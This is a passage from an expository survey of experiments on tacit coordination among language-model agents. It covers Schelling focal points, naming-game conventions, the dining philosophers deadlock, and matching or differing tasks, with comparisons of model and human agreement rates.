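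Even so, they may not recognise when they are about to rely on an arbitrary code. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested this with a much smaller game in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, hidden from Bob by a wall, and Bob has to guess which it is. A correct guess earns them 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can turn on a light for Bob or leave it off without losing points, or she can give up 5 points to remove the wall. Each player can also end the game for a very small reward.

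The light works perfectly if both players take "on" to mean the same animal, cat or dog. If neither can know which meaning the other uses, the light is worth 0 points on average, while removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5. Removing the wall is therefore the better choice for players who have never met.

The researchers asked five leading models of late 2025 to write programs for the game and told them that their programs would have to play with other programs. Each program contained instructions for both Alice and Bob.

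| Model that wrote the program | Alice and Bob from one program | From two programs by the same model | From programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |

Nearly every program used the light. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each chose the same code consistently enough for their own programs to work together, so for these two models the same training produced the same convention. Each of the other three models often wrote programs that contradicted each other. The scores for two programs by the same model are rough because they come from only three pairs per model. But every model averaged less than a quarter of the safe 5 points when its programs played with those of other models.

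The models looked for a natural code but chose different ones. Some paired the cat with "on" because they put both first in their lists. Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, and so paired the cat with "off". Alphabetical order would not give agents working in different languages the same code either, since "cat" comes before "dog" in English but *Katze* comes after *Hund* in German.

Models that chose each move themselves instead of writing a program made similar mistakes. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, then used the light anyway. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that the light's natural meaning was the opposite of what Alice intended.

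Telling models that their partner was an identical copy made things worse. As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75 per cent of the time before it was told this, but only about 5 per cent of the time afterwards. Instead, it turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing about which animal it was. The model acted as if it and its copy shared a code, though it had no consistent code.

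More capable models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 5 removed the wall 74 per cent of the time when set to reason at length, but never when set to reason briefly. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it 11 per cent of the time at the higher setting, far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Among smaller models, longer reasoning sometimes lowered scores because the models became more likely to infer a convention that didn't exist.

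### When to ignore the labels

Hayler and colleagues found that they could fix the cat-and-dog game by giving every agent a short written instruction to avoid any code or division of roles that could be replaced by an equivalent one. This principle is close to a verbal statement of other-play. With it, four models scored exactly 5 in all sixteen pairings.

The same principle lowered scores when a game like this lasted ten rounds. Partners can use the early rounds to learn what a signal means, then earn 10 points in each later round. Without the principle, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged about 96 points with a copy of itself, and GPT-5.2 about 83. With it, both averaged 50, because they gave up points for certainty in every round and never built up a shared history.

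Ignoring labels can also waste a useful focal point. In another game, one player holds card 1 or card 2 and can signal by choosing A or C. Either pairing of letters with numbers can earn 10 points, while a safe action, B, earns 8. Programs written by different models averaged 9.53, because nearly all of them matched A with 1 and C with 2. In a version where only the reverse pairing could always earn 10, the average fell to 6.48 because some programs followed the payoffs and others followed the order of the labels.

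So the agents need to judge whether a label will suggest the same thing to both of them. Letters and numbers can do this because they have a familiar order, but a light bulb has no familiar connection with cats.

### A group settles on a name

Agents that play repeatedly can create a connection where none existed. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, studied this with the naming game. Most of their experiments used groups of 24 copies of the same language model. The computer repeatedly drew two at random, and each chose one of ten letters as a name. Both gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't.

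Each agent could see the results of its last five games, including what its partners had chosen. It did not know it belonged to a group, and nothing rewarded the group for agreeing as a whole. The experimenters shuffled the list of letters each time so that agents couldn't match by choosing whichever came first.

At first, paired agents rarely chose the same letter. Then one letter became more common, and soon every agent was using it. Three of the four models tested reached this point by about the fifteenth round of play across the group, while the oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also settled on a single letter.

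The process resembles self-play in Hanabi, except that the shared history is spread over many agents. In a version with only two names, Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents that matched their partner in their first game used the same name again 99.4 per cent of the time. After a miss, they switched to their partner's name 97.3 per cent of the time. A name that does well early, even by luck, therefore gains users quickly.

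Separate groups sometimes settled on different names. Some of the ten letters were more likely to win than others, and the favourites differed between models. When the list included the whole alphabet, groups always settled on A, because individual agents strongly preferred it from the start. A was an ordinary focal point in this case, so a group's history had little effect on its choice.

Groups could favour a name that individual agents did not. Llama 3.1 agents with no memory chose Q 49 per cent of the time and M 51 per cent, too close to an even split to show a real preference. The preference appeared in how agents responded to past games. An agent that had played M against Q, then Q against M, chose M next 85 per cent of the time. An agent with the opposite history chose Q only 45 per cent of the time, whereas the figure would also have been 85 per cent if the model had treated the two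 letters alike. Over many games, differences like this led most groups to M.

### What changes with the size of the group

If chance and a slight preference both influence the result, the size of the group should affect which matters more. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, using two names at a time and the same five-game memory. Because running thousands of language models together would have been very expensive, they recorded how likely a model was to choose each name after each of the 1,365 possible histories, then used these probabilities to simulate the groups.

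In one example, groups of GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African". The researchers used socially loaded words because they wanted to study bias. The table shows how often a group settled on "African". The last column shows how often two separate groups would settle on the same word, calculated from these figures.

| Agents in the group | Chance of settling on "African" | Chance that two separate groups agree |
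|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.599 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.720 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.981 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Two groups of three agents would settle on the same word barely more than half the time, even though all six agents are copies of the same model, because a few early matches can decide the result in a group that small. In a large group, lucky matches for one word mostly cancel out lucky matches for the other, so the model's slight preference for one of the words decides the result.

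The group size at which the result became certain varied widely. Two agents were enough for Llama with the words "short" and "tall", but chance still affected the result in groups of around 10,000 Qwen agents with the words "Black" and "White". In a few cases, groups did not settle on one word. Large groups of Llama agents, for example, kept using both "old" and "young".

Asking one agent which word it prefers is a poor way to predict which word a group will settle on. Single Llama agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

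Large groups reach the same result partly because all their agents start with empty memories. A group that already has a convention may keep it, even if a new group would choose the other name. Ashery and colleagues tested this by giving every agent a memory of only one name, then adding agents that always used the other. The share of added agents needed to change the convention ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the name. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker name even when no such agents were added.

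Increasing group size also doesn't help a group of one model agree with a group of another. When Flint and colleagues had groups choose between the words "her" and "his", groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his". Single agents of all four models had shown nearly the same preferences. Small Qwen and Llama groups might still agree by luck, but once both groups are large enough for their results to be certain, they will always choose different words.

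## Copies of one language model asked to name a city

Ballestero and colleagues put the same twelve open questions to 301 people in the United States and to 16 language models, including versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT, DeepSeek and Llama. The questions asked for things like a city, a colour, a disease or a positive number. The models had no earlier games to learn from, unlike the copies of a language model in the naming game, which could learn from their last five.

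The experiment kept the picking and matching tasks of the 1994 study and added a third, which was to give a different answer from a partner's. Each person did one task and could win an extra $1. The researchers asked each model every question 50 times per task, each time in a new conversation, and collected 28,800 answers. In the matching and differing tasks, they told the model that another language model was answering the same question.

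The table shows the average agreement rate over the twelve questions.

| Who answers | Just pick | Try to match | Try to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

Copies matched more than twice as often as people, and even two different models matched much more often than two people. The people all lived in the same country and spoke fluent English, so they shared much of their culture. But copies that were trying to differ still gave the same answer 27 per cent of the time, about seven times as often as people did.

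### Sameness by default and sameness by strategy

Ballestero and colleagues distinguish two sources of agreement. Agents may give the same answer by default, with no reason to match, or they may deliberately make their answers more or less alike because they have thought about what a partner will say. The picking task measures default sameness, and the change in agreement when agents are asked to match or differ instead measures strategic sameness.

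Most of the copies' success at matching came from their tendency to choose the same city anyway. They agreed 58 per cent of the time when simply picking a city, and trying to match added only 14 percentage points. People started from a much lower rate, and trying to match added 17 points, more than doubling it. However, trying to match removed a third of the copies' disagreements and only a fifth of the people's, so it is hard to say which group was better at reasoning about a partner.

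The reward for matching may not be the only reason the models' agreement increased. The matching instructions, unlike the picking instructions, also told them to think thoroughly before answering. The matching and differing instructions are easier to compare because they differ only in whether the two answers should be the same. Agreement was 72 per cent when the models had to match and 27 per cent when they had to differ, so they did respond to the goal.

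The question about positive numbers gives the clearest sign of strategic sameness. When the models were picking, 5.8 per cent of their answers were "1" and 37 per cent were "7". When they were trying to match, 78.8 per cent were "1". A model that predicted what others tend to pick would have said 7, so this looks like Schelling salience. However, the models may have learned the answer from texts about Schelling's question, and the experiment doesn't show whether they followed that precedent or worked out the answer afresh.

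The people followed Schelling's reasoning much less often. Of those trying to match, 22 per cent wrote "1" and 33 per cent wrote "2". In New Haven, two-fifths wrote "1".

Many models also wrote out their reasoning, and the researchers had another model classify it. When trying to match, the models mostly wrote about what others would find obvious or which answer was a natural meeting point. This reasoning was 68 percentage points more common than in the picking task, but agreement rose by only 14 points. Much of the reasoning therefore led to answers the models would have given anyway.

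### When trying to match makes matching harder

The averages hide large differences between models.

| Model | Just pick | Try to match | Try to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek 70B | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek 8B | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.12 |

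Copies of DeepSeek 70B agreed twice as often when they tried to match as when they simply picked a city, but copies of Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Phi-4 agreed less often. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote no reasoning when picking and nearly seven sentences per answer when matching. The added reasoning may have lowered agreement because a model that considers several good candidates can settle on different ones in different conversations. Copies of Claude 4 Sonnet would have agreed more often if both had answered as if nobody had mentioned a partner.

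Gemma 3 agreed with its copies about 92 per cent of the time, whatever the task. This could be because it ignored the instruction to differ, or because it followed the instruction by choosing an unusual answer but chose the same one every time.

### Paris, New York and the month of November

People and models often had different focal points. The next table gives the most common answers, with the 16 models pooled.

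| Question | People picking | People matching | Models picking | Models matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | Paris, 14% | New York, 50% | Tokyo, 45% | Paris, 53% |
| Letter | A, 42% | A, 73% | A, 27% | E, 50% |
| Month | April, 12% | November, 36% | January, 23% | January, 51% |
| Disease | Cancer, 33% | Cancer, 51% | Diabetes, 29% | Influenza, 33% |
| Car maker | Ford, 29% | Ford, 47% | Toyota, 92% | Toyota, 98% |

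The models mostly named Tokyo when picking a city, but only 8 per cent of their answers were Tokyo when they tried to match. They switched to Paris and, less often, New York, while the Americans switched to New York. These answers imply that a person and a model drawn at random would name the same city about 26 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for two people.

The people probably chose November because they took part on 24 November 2025. Like the Swiss officer candidates who wrote the current year, they could use the date, which their partner also knew. The models' instructions did not mention the date, and the models favoured January, the first month.

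The models' focal point was not always stronger than people's. On the letter question, the models split almost evenly between "A", the first letter of the alphabet, and "E", the most common letter in English. Two of their answers drawn at random would match about 47 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for people, most of whom said "A". The models were also more divided than people about diseases. But nearly all their answers about cars were "Toyota" even when they had no reason to match, so trying to match could hardly increase their agreement.

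### Everyone picks the same obscure answer

Players in the differing task win when their answers differ. Copies succeeded 73 per cent of the time, people 96 per cent and pairs of different models 91 per cent. Differing should be easier than matching, because two players choosing letters at random would differ 25 times out of 26.

The models usually tried to choose something rare, which is a poor way to differ if everyone chooses the same rare thing, and they often did. About a third of their letters were "Q", whereas no letter made up more than about 7 per cent of the people's answers. Two of the models' letters drawn at random would match at least 15 per cent of the time, four times as often as under random choice. Among cities, Ulaanbaatar and Kyoto each made up 17 per cent of the models' answers. Since each model answered 50 times, at least three models must have named Ulaanbaatar.

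The models knew many other valid answers. When the researchers asked them to list 100, they could generally produce most of them, and they could list all the letters and months. The researchers then asked each model to choose at random from its own list, and agreement between copies fell from 27 per cent to 12 per cent. Most of the lists had close to 100 entries, so perfectly random choice would have given only about 2 per cent on average, which shows that the models were still poor at randomising.

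An answer chosen from a list matched one given in the ordinary differing task only 4 per cent of the time, even when both came from the same model. Two copies can therefore do well at differing if one picks from a list and the other looks for something obscure, but they have to know which of them does which.

### Changing the temperature, the persona or the partner

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word. Ballestero and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten models at the lowest and highest temperatures available. The lowest setting raised agreement in all three tasks, which helped copies match but made them worse at differing. The highest setting lowered agreement, but the change was not statistically significant. At both settings, models were still better than people at matching and worse at differing.

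Another way to make copies less alike is to give them different personas. The researchers told each copy to answer as a person with a particular age, gender, occupation, ethnicity and education, taken from the human participants. This moved the copies' agreement rates closer to those of people, but they still did much worse than people at differing. Across all pairs of models, personas made matching harder without making differing easier.

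Telling models that their partner was an identical copy had little effect on average. Agreement rose by 1.7 percentage points in the matching task and fell by 2.0 in the differing task, and both changes could easily be due to chance. However, models that don't reason at length before answering got significantly better at differing. Randomising also came up more often in the written reasoning when models were told about the copy.

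This result is milder than the one Hayler and colleagues got with the cat and the dog, where the same information did harm. There, the information affected two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, as well as GPT-5.2. The smaller models chose to remove the wall more than 95 per cent of the time when they saw a dog, but only about half the time once they knew that their partner was a copy. Cities and numbers are safer than a light bulb because the copies already tend to favour the same few cities and numbers.

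### Five agents and five forks

When agents act on a shared resource at the same moment, choosing the same action can be harmful. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested this with the dining philosophers, a standard problem in computer science. Five agents sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each agent needs the forks on both sides to eat. If all five reach for the left fork at once, each ends up with one fork and nobody can eat. *DPBench* counted this as a deadlock as soon as it happened, although an agent could still have put its fork down. It also counted games in which the agents ran out of time.

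Five copies of GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25 per cent of games. The rate was 55 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, 70 for Grok 4.1, 77 for Llama 4 Maverick and 90 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that moved at random deadlocked in 13 per cent. Each model played 20 to 30 games, which is too few to clearly distinguish GPT-5.2 from random play, but the other models did worse.

When agents took turns and could see what the previous agent had done, GPT-5.2, Gemini and Llama never deadlocked. Claude still failed in 60 per cent of games, mainly because its copies kept waiting until time ran out.

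The researchers then tried to help Gemini, the model that failed most often, in the version where everyone moves at once.

| What changed | Games that deadlocked |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% |
| One round of messages before each move | 87% |
| Three rounds of messages before each move | 0% |
| Instruction to think about what the others will do | 5% |
| Instruction to wait a turn or two at random | 0% |
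| Even-numbered agents take the right fork first, odd-numbered the left | 0% |

One round of messages may have failed because all the agents announced their plans at the same time and had no chance to respond. Three rounds gave them time to coordinate. Random waiting also worked, but the agents averaged only 0.28 meals per step as a group, compared with 0.73 under the rule about odd and even numbers. Like the rule in Oberlin, the odd-even rule uses a difference that the agents already know about.

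### Why a name tag is not enough

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, gave two copies of a model a task with eight targets, such as coloured balls. The copies acted at the same time and could not communicate. In one version, they collected a target only if exactly one of them chose it, and in another, only if both did.

With the temperature at zero, which removes the randomness from a model's choices, the pair never completed the first version. Calling one agent "Leader" and the other "Follower" did not help, because the names distinguished the agents without specifying which target each should take. Both chose the most conspicuous target, collided, revised their choices in the same way and collided again.

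Randomness helps only up to a point. If both agents choose option k with probability p_k, they collide with probability Σ p_k², which is at least 1/K when there are K options. With eight targets they can therefore choose different ones at most 7/8 of the time. To finish in the minimum of four steps, they must also avoid colliding when six, four and two targets remain. The probability of doing all this is at most

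7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.27.

Yuan and colleagues then gave the agents ten steps and compared several ways of instructing them. They told each agent whether it was the Leader or the Follower. The table shows how often the pair collected all eight targets, including in a version that mixed the two kinds.

| What each agent does | Must take different targets | Must take the same target | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
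| Takes the most useful action | 41% | 97% | 57% |
| Chooses what stands out | 47% | 42% | 50% |
| Predicts the partner and responds | 73% | 87% | 54% |
| Works out a division of the task from the scene and its role | 99% | 100% | 99% |

An agent that predicted its partner's choice was right more than 90 per cent of the time when the two had to meet, but only about 30 per cent when they had to separate. If an agent predicts that its partner will take the red ball, it has a reason to take a different one. But if the partner makes the same prediction, it will leave the red ball too. In the researchers' own method, which succeeded, each agent decides whether a target needs one agent or two, puts the targets in order and takes the part that its role suggests.

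These results come from one fairly small model, Qwen3.5-35B. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models, including the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. They told each model only that its counterpart was running the same model, and shuffled the labels so that it couldn't succeed by choosing the first option. On their scoring scale, 1 is the best joint outcome, −1 is the worst, and 0 is a standard equilibrium for players who can't communicate.

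GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 both in games where copies had to match and in games where they had to differ. Several smaller models did well at matching but scored below −0.5 at differing, so their copies usually chose the same action. Two players using the same random plan could not do much better than 0 in a simple differing game. GPT-5.6 Luna's copies must therefore have used some difference between them to take separate roles, perhaps that one was Player 1 in the payoff table and the other Player 2. The researchers didn't test the two newest models in teams, where most of the smaller ones did poorly.

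### When every player tries to fix the same mistake

People can take on separate roles without anyone assigning them. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compares people and models in a game where each member of a group submits a number and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The players don't see one another's numbers. After each round, they learn either how far their total was from the target or only whether it was too high or too low.

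If five players' total is 25 too high and each subtracts 25, the total falls by 125 and ends up 100 too low. The models also overcorrected, though not by this much. When told the size of the error, groups of models changed their total by about 1.39 times that amount on average, compared with 0.77 times for groups of people. An error of +100 would therefore become about −39 for the models and +23 for the people.

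In groups of ten or more that knew the size of their error, 19 per cent of people kept the same number for a whole game. None of the models ever did this. When a player keeps the same number, fewer players are adjusting, so the group is less likely to overshoot.

The models were fairly old, among them Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and they did not always do worse than people. When groups of two or three learned only whether they were too high or too low, models that reasoned step by step finished sooner than people.

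Real vehicles can have the same problem. Hayler and colleagues cite a 2024 video of two self-driving Waymo cars that met at a narrow passage and hesitated because each was yielding to the other. Yielding works well with a human driver who takes the chance to go first, but neither car did.

### Five matches in a row

Separated agents often have to make several choices, and one mismatch may be enough to spoil the result. If two agents match on each choice with probability a, and the choices are independent, they match on all k choices with probability a^k.

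| Number of choices | Copies of one model | Different models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.000008 |

Copies match 2.3 times as often as people on a single choice and nearly 70 times as often on five in a row, but they still fail to match on all five about four times out of five. To have an even chance of matching on every choice, a pair needs an agreement rate of 0.87 per choice for five choices and 0.993 for 100. People do better when the aim is to differ. They would avoid giving the same answer on five questions 82 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for copies.

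These figures are only a guide, because agreement rates vary between models and questions. At the rates they achieved when trying to match, two copies of Gemma 3 would agree five times in a row about 66 per cent of the time, while two copies of DeepSeek 8B would do so less than 1 per cent of the time.

The choices may also depend on one another. If two agents write a plan in which each step follows from the last, one early difference could make all the later steps differ. But if they can answer every question with one shared rule, such as alphabetical order, the probability that they match on all of them is the probability that both thought of the rule.

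### Sharing an answer that nobody else can guess

Two agents with nearly identical memories could try to avoid this decline by combining everything they remember. Bogdanov and Mossel (2010), in *On extracting common random bits from correlated sources*, proved a limit on how well this can work when the answer has to be random.

In their problem, Alice and Bob each receive a long string of random bits (0s and 1s). Each of Bob's bits is the same as Alice's with probability 1 − ε, independently of the others. Without communicating, they each have to produce k bits, with every possible string of k bits equally likely, and they want to produce the same ones. The simplest plan is for both to copy out their first k bits, which succeeds with probability (1 − ε)^k. Bogdanov and Mossel showed that no plan can succeed with probability greater than

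2^(−kε/(1 − ε)),

however many bits Alice and Bob receive. The table gives the results when 1 per cent of the bits differ.

| Random bits they need to share | Copy out the first k bits | Limit for any plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.0009 |

The main step in the proof bounds the probability that Alice and Bob both give a particular answer. If Alice gives it with probability p and Bob uses the same rule, this probability is at most p^(1/(1 − ε)), which equals p × p^(ε/(1 − ε)). Here p is 2^(−k) for every answer, so adding up over all 2^k answers gives the limit. A further step shows that using different rules does not help.

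The limit does not apply to ordinary focal points such as "Paris" and "1", which are useful because they are predictable. Alice and Bob can match every time by both writing a string of zeros, whatever they have received. More generally, if no answer has a probability above 2^(−t), the limit is 2^(−tε/(1 − ε)). When both are certain to give one fixed answer, t is 0 and the limit is 1.

It matters when the agents also need to be unpredictable to someone else. Suppose two people want to meet without being found by a third who knows them well. They can't use the most obvious place, because the third person will look there. If their memories differed in the way the theorem assumes, with 1 per cent of the details wrong, they could make at most about 100 unpredictable yes-or-no choices and still have an even chance of matching on all of them. They could avoid this problem by agreeing on a secret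 list before they parted.

Unlike Alice and Bob's memories, the numbers that make up a language model are exactly the same in every copy. For this part of the copies' memory, ε is 0, and the limit is 1 for a string of any length. With the same input and no randomness, two copies could produce the same long sequence, and someone without access to the model might be unable to predict it. If the copies receive different inputs or sample their words at random, a match is no longer guaranteed. Two different models trained on much of the same text are more like people with overlapping memories, but what they have learned does not differ by independent random errors, so the formula can't be used to calculate how often they will match.

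## Language models on the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions

Questions such as "name a city" leave the answer open. The Amsterdam and Nottingham experiments also used short lists of options, which make it easier to see what a player passed over. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave these lists to more than 20 language models and compared the results with those of the original participants. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options shuffled each time.

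They kept the three original tasks, except that a model had to guess or match the choice of another language model. The table shows agreement rates averaged over the questions and normalised so that random choice would score about 1. The Llama column pools three versions of Meta's model, and the Qwen column pools two versions of Alibaba's.

| Questions | Task | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
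| Amsterdam | Just pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam | Guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam | Match | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham | Just pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham | Guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham | Match | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

When they were just picking, people agreed only a little more often than chance, while the models agreed about twice as often. Trying to match raised people's scores by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham, but raised Llama's by only 0.22 and 0.29, and Qwen's by 0.15 in both. As Ballestero and colleagues found with open questions, most of the models' agreement was present even when they had no reason to match.

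People did better on the Nottingham questions than a mix of Llama, Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-oss models. Using models from a single family raised agreement on every task, which is useful to someone who controls both agents. The researchers write that people still did better than these models on the Nottingham questions, except at picking, but their table shows Llama ahead at matching and Qwen just behind.

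They also tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, but their main analysis covers Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss. Newer models may not make all of the mistakes described below.

### Money, chocolate or nothing

One Nottingham question offered five options: win champagne, win chocolate, win money, win nothing and win a trophy. People who were trying to match scored 4.33 out of 5, meaning about nine in ten of them chose money. When the models were asked to match, they most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71, slightly below the 2.80 they scored when just picking an option.

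The researchers then added an instruction that strongly recommended choosing an option "entirely different from the others". The models' score rose to 3.25, but they then chose "win nothing" most often. This is a reasonable odd one out because it is the only option without a prize. People in Amsterdam often did well with answers of this kind, but "win nothing" would have matched almost nobody's answer in Nottingham.

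The same thing happened with Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People mostly chose Florida and scored 2.88. The models did not settle on one name and tended to choose whichever came first. With the added instruction, they turned to Ontario, the only one outside the United States, and scored 2.86. Despite the similar scores, a person who chose Florida and a model that chose Ontario would both have earned nothing if paired. The models also chose Ontario much more consistently when just picking, scoring 4.96.

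A third question listed Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. The great majority of people who were guessing or matching chose Saturday night, while the models mostly split their answers between two of the times. An even split between two options gives a score of 2.5, so a group can score much better than chance without having a single focal point.

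The researchers used GPT-5.2 to help sort the answers by how they stood out, looking for a general explanation. An option can be the only one with some property, the only one without it, the central one, or the largest or smallest. On the Amsterdam questions, people favoured extreme options when picking and guessing, but switched to the only option without some property when they had to match. On the Nottingham questions, the models leaned towards central options, while people chose from a wider range of these types.

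Aharon and colleagues think this preference may explain the models' weaker results in Nottingham. The explanation is loose because an answer could belong to several groups at once. The central year in a list is easy to identify, but it is much less clear which option is central among champagne, chocolate, money, nothing and a trophy.

### Why the first option is a poor fallback

When nothing else stood out, models often chose the first option and explained that another model would probably do the same. This would have worked if both models had seen the same list. Most of Schelling's respondents apparently used the order of the names to break the tie between Jones and Robinson.

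Here, though, the researchers had shuffled the options. If two agents see the same five options in separately shuffled orders and both follow the rule "choose the first", they will usually choose different options. They match one time in five, as they would by choosing at random.

The fallback lowers agreement even if only some agents use it. Suppose half of them choose money and the other half choose the first option on a shuffled list. Two agents both choose money a quarter of the time, and then they always match. Otherwise, at least one takes the first option, and they match one time in five. The agreement rate is 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/5 = 0.40, compared with 1 if every agent chose money.

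The models' approach was partly excusable because they were not told that the order of the options would vary. An agent in that position has to estimate the probability, r, that its partner sees the options in the same order. Two agents who both choose the first of five options match with probability r + (1 − r)/5. On the question about prizes, the models' ordinary answers matched about 54 per cent of the time, so choosing the first option would have done better only if r was above about 43 per cent.

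### When reasoning finds a cleverer answer

GPT-oss can reason at low, medium or high effort before answering. The researchers found no clear evidence that more effort helped it match, and some of its answers suggest why.

One question offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. The year 2000 is round, begins with a different digit and is far from the others. Most people who were guessing chose it, though 1981 was popular among those who were just picking. Aharon and colleagues suggest that local events made some of the earlier years stand out. Those years could also have been the birth years of many of the students.

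Models frequently chose 1979 because it is the only prime number on the list. The researchers treat this as a failure of numerical common sense. 1979 is indeed the only prime, and two agents who both noticed this would match, but few people would notice it or expect a partner to.

Local knowledge could mislead a model too. When the researchers told the larger GPT-oss model that it came from Nottingham and set it to reason at length, it often chose 1978, the year the football club Nottingham Forest won the English league. A person from Nottingham might know about the win and still answer 2000. The model also chose red from a list of colours because red is the club's colour.

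In each case, the model found a good reason for an answer but didn't establish that its partner would find the same reason. Longer reasoning can make this worse by producing more plausible candidates. The researchers report that the extra reasoning often ended in an arbitrary tie-break, which brings the agents back to something like choosing the first option.

### Telling a model that it comes from Nottingham

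The "culture" prompt was the most successful remedy. It described the model and a human partner as both being from Nottingham, or from Amsterdam for the other questions, and instructed the model to choose what a person from that city would like to do or obtain. On the question about times of the week, models given this prompt almost always chose Saturday night, and their score rose to 4.74.

| Instruction when trying to match | Llama, Amsterdam | Qwen, Amsterdam | Llama, Nottingham | Qwen, Nottingham |
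|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 2.24 | 1.92 | 2.50 | 2.14 |
| Culture | 2.59 | 2.80 | 2.66 | 2.31 |
| Choose something entirely different | 2.39 | 2.17 | 2.29 | 1.69 |
| Consider four ways of standing out | 2.17 | 2.08 | 2.05 | 1.77 |

The culture prompt also lifted the mixed group of models above people on the Nottingham questions. It did not help with Florida, which suggests that the models couldn't always work out the local preference.

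Part of the improvement may have little to do with culture. The prompt also changed the partner from a model to a person and asked for something both would like, which is itself a rule for choosing. Because every agent received the same prompt, the researchers in effect gave them an agreement before they were separated.

But a shared instruction helps only if the agents apply it the same way. The last prompt in the table listed the four ways of standing out and which should take priority, yet it lowered scores in three of the four columns. An agent following it had to decide which properties counted before it could look for the option that was unique, extreme or central. "Do what someone from Nottingham would like" is vaguer, but it seems to have left the models fewer decisions.

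Combining answers from people and GPT-oss into one group lowered the matching-task score, compared with people alone, by 0.54 on the Amsterdam questions and 0.87 on the Nottingham ones. The culture prompt reduced these losses to 0.09 and 0.49. The instruction to choose something entirely different removed the loss in Amsterdam but increased it to 1.04 in Nottingham, where people less often looked for the odd one out.

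The Nottingham loss is larger than it may look. If half of the combined group were people, a quarter of the pairs drawn from it would contain two people, a quarter two models, and half one of each. People scored about 2.18 and the combined group about 1.31. Even if the models had matched one another no better than chance, the mixed pairs could have scored only

2 × (1.31 − 2.18/4 − 1/4) = 1.03.

If the models matched one another more often than that, pairs of a model and a person matched less often than they would have by choosing at random. A model's score with other models is therefore a very poor guide to its score with a person.

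### Five companies' models and 75 prompts

Models from different companies may also have trouble matching one another's answers. The blog post *Can LLMs Coordinate?* describes a test of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 on 75 short prompts, such as "An island" or "A surprising word". Each model was told that it was playing with other AI models and would earn a point for each one that gave the same answer. Answers that differed only in capitalization or punctuation counted as the same.

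A model could therefore earn up to 4 points per prompt. GPT-5 averaged 1.84, and the others between 1.64 and 1.71. The five models earned 644 points in total. Each matching pair earns two points, so 322 of the 750 possible pairs matched, an agreement rate of 0.43. This is below the 0.53 that pairs of different models achieved on the twelve questions about cities, colours and so on, though many of the 75 prompts were deliberately awkward.

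| Prompt | Answers |
|---|---|
| A number between 1 and 10 | All five said 7 |
| A minor lake | All five said "pond" |
| A minor town in the USA | Four said Springfield |
| The worst country | Four said North Korea, Claude said "None" |
| An animal | Grok said "llama", the others "dog" or "cat" |
| A rich man | Five different answers |

The agreement on "pond" is impressive because most people asked for a lake would not name a pond first. Many lakes are minor, and any famous one is a bad example. The models all avoided this difficulty by answering with a word for a small body of water instead of naming a particular lake. Four of them solved a similar problem by answering "An unusual phrase" with "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", the linguist Noam Chomsky's well-known example of a grammatical sentence that makes no sense.

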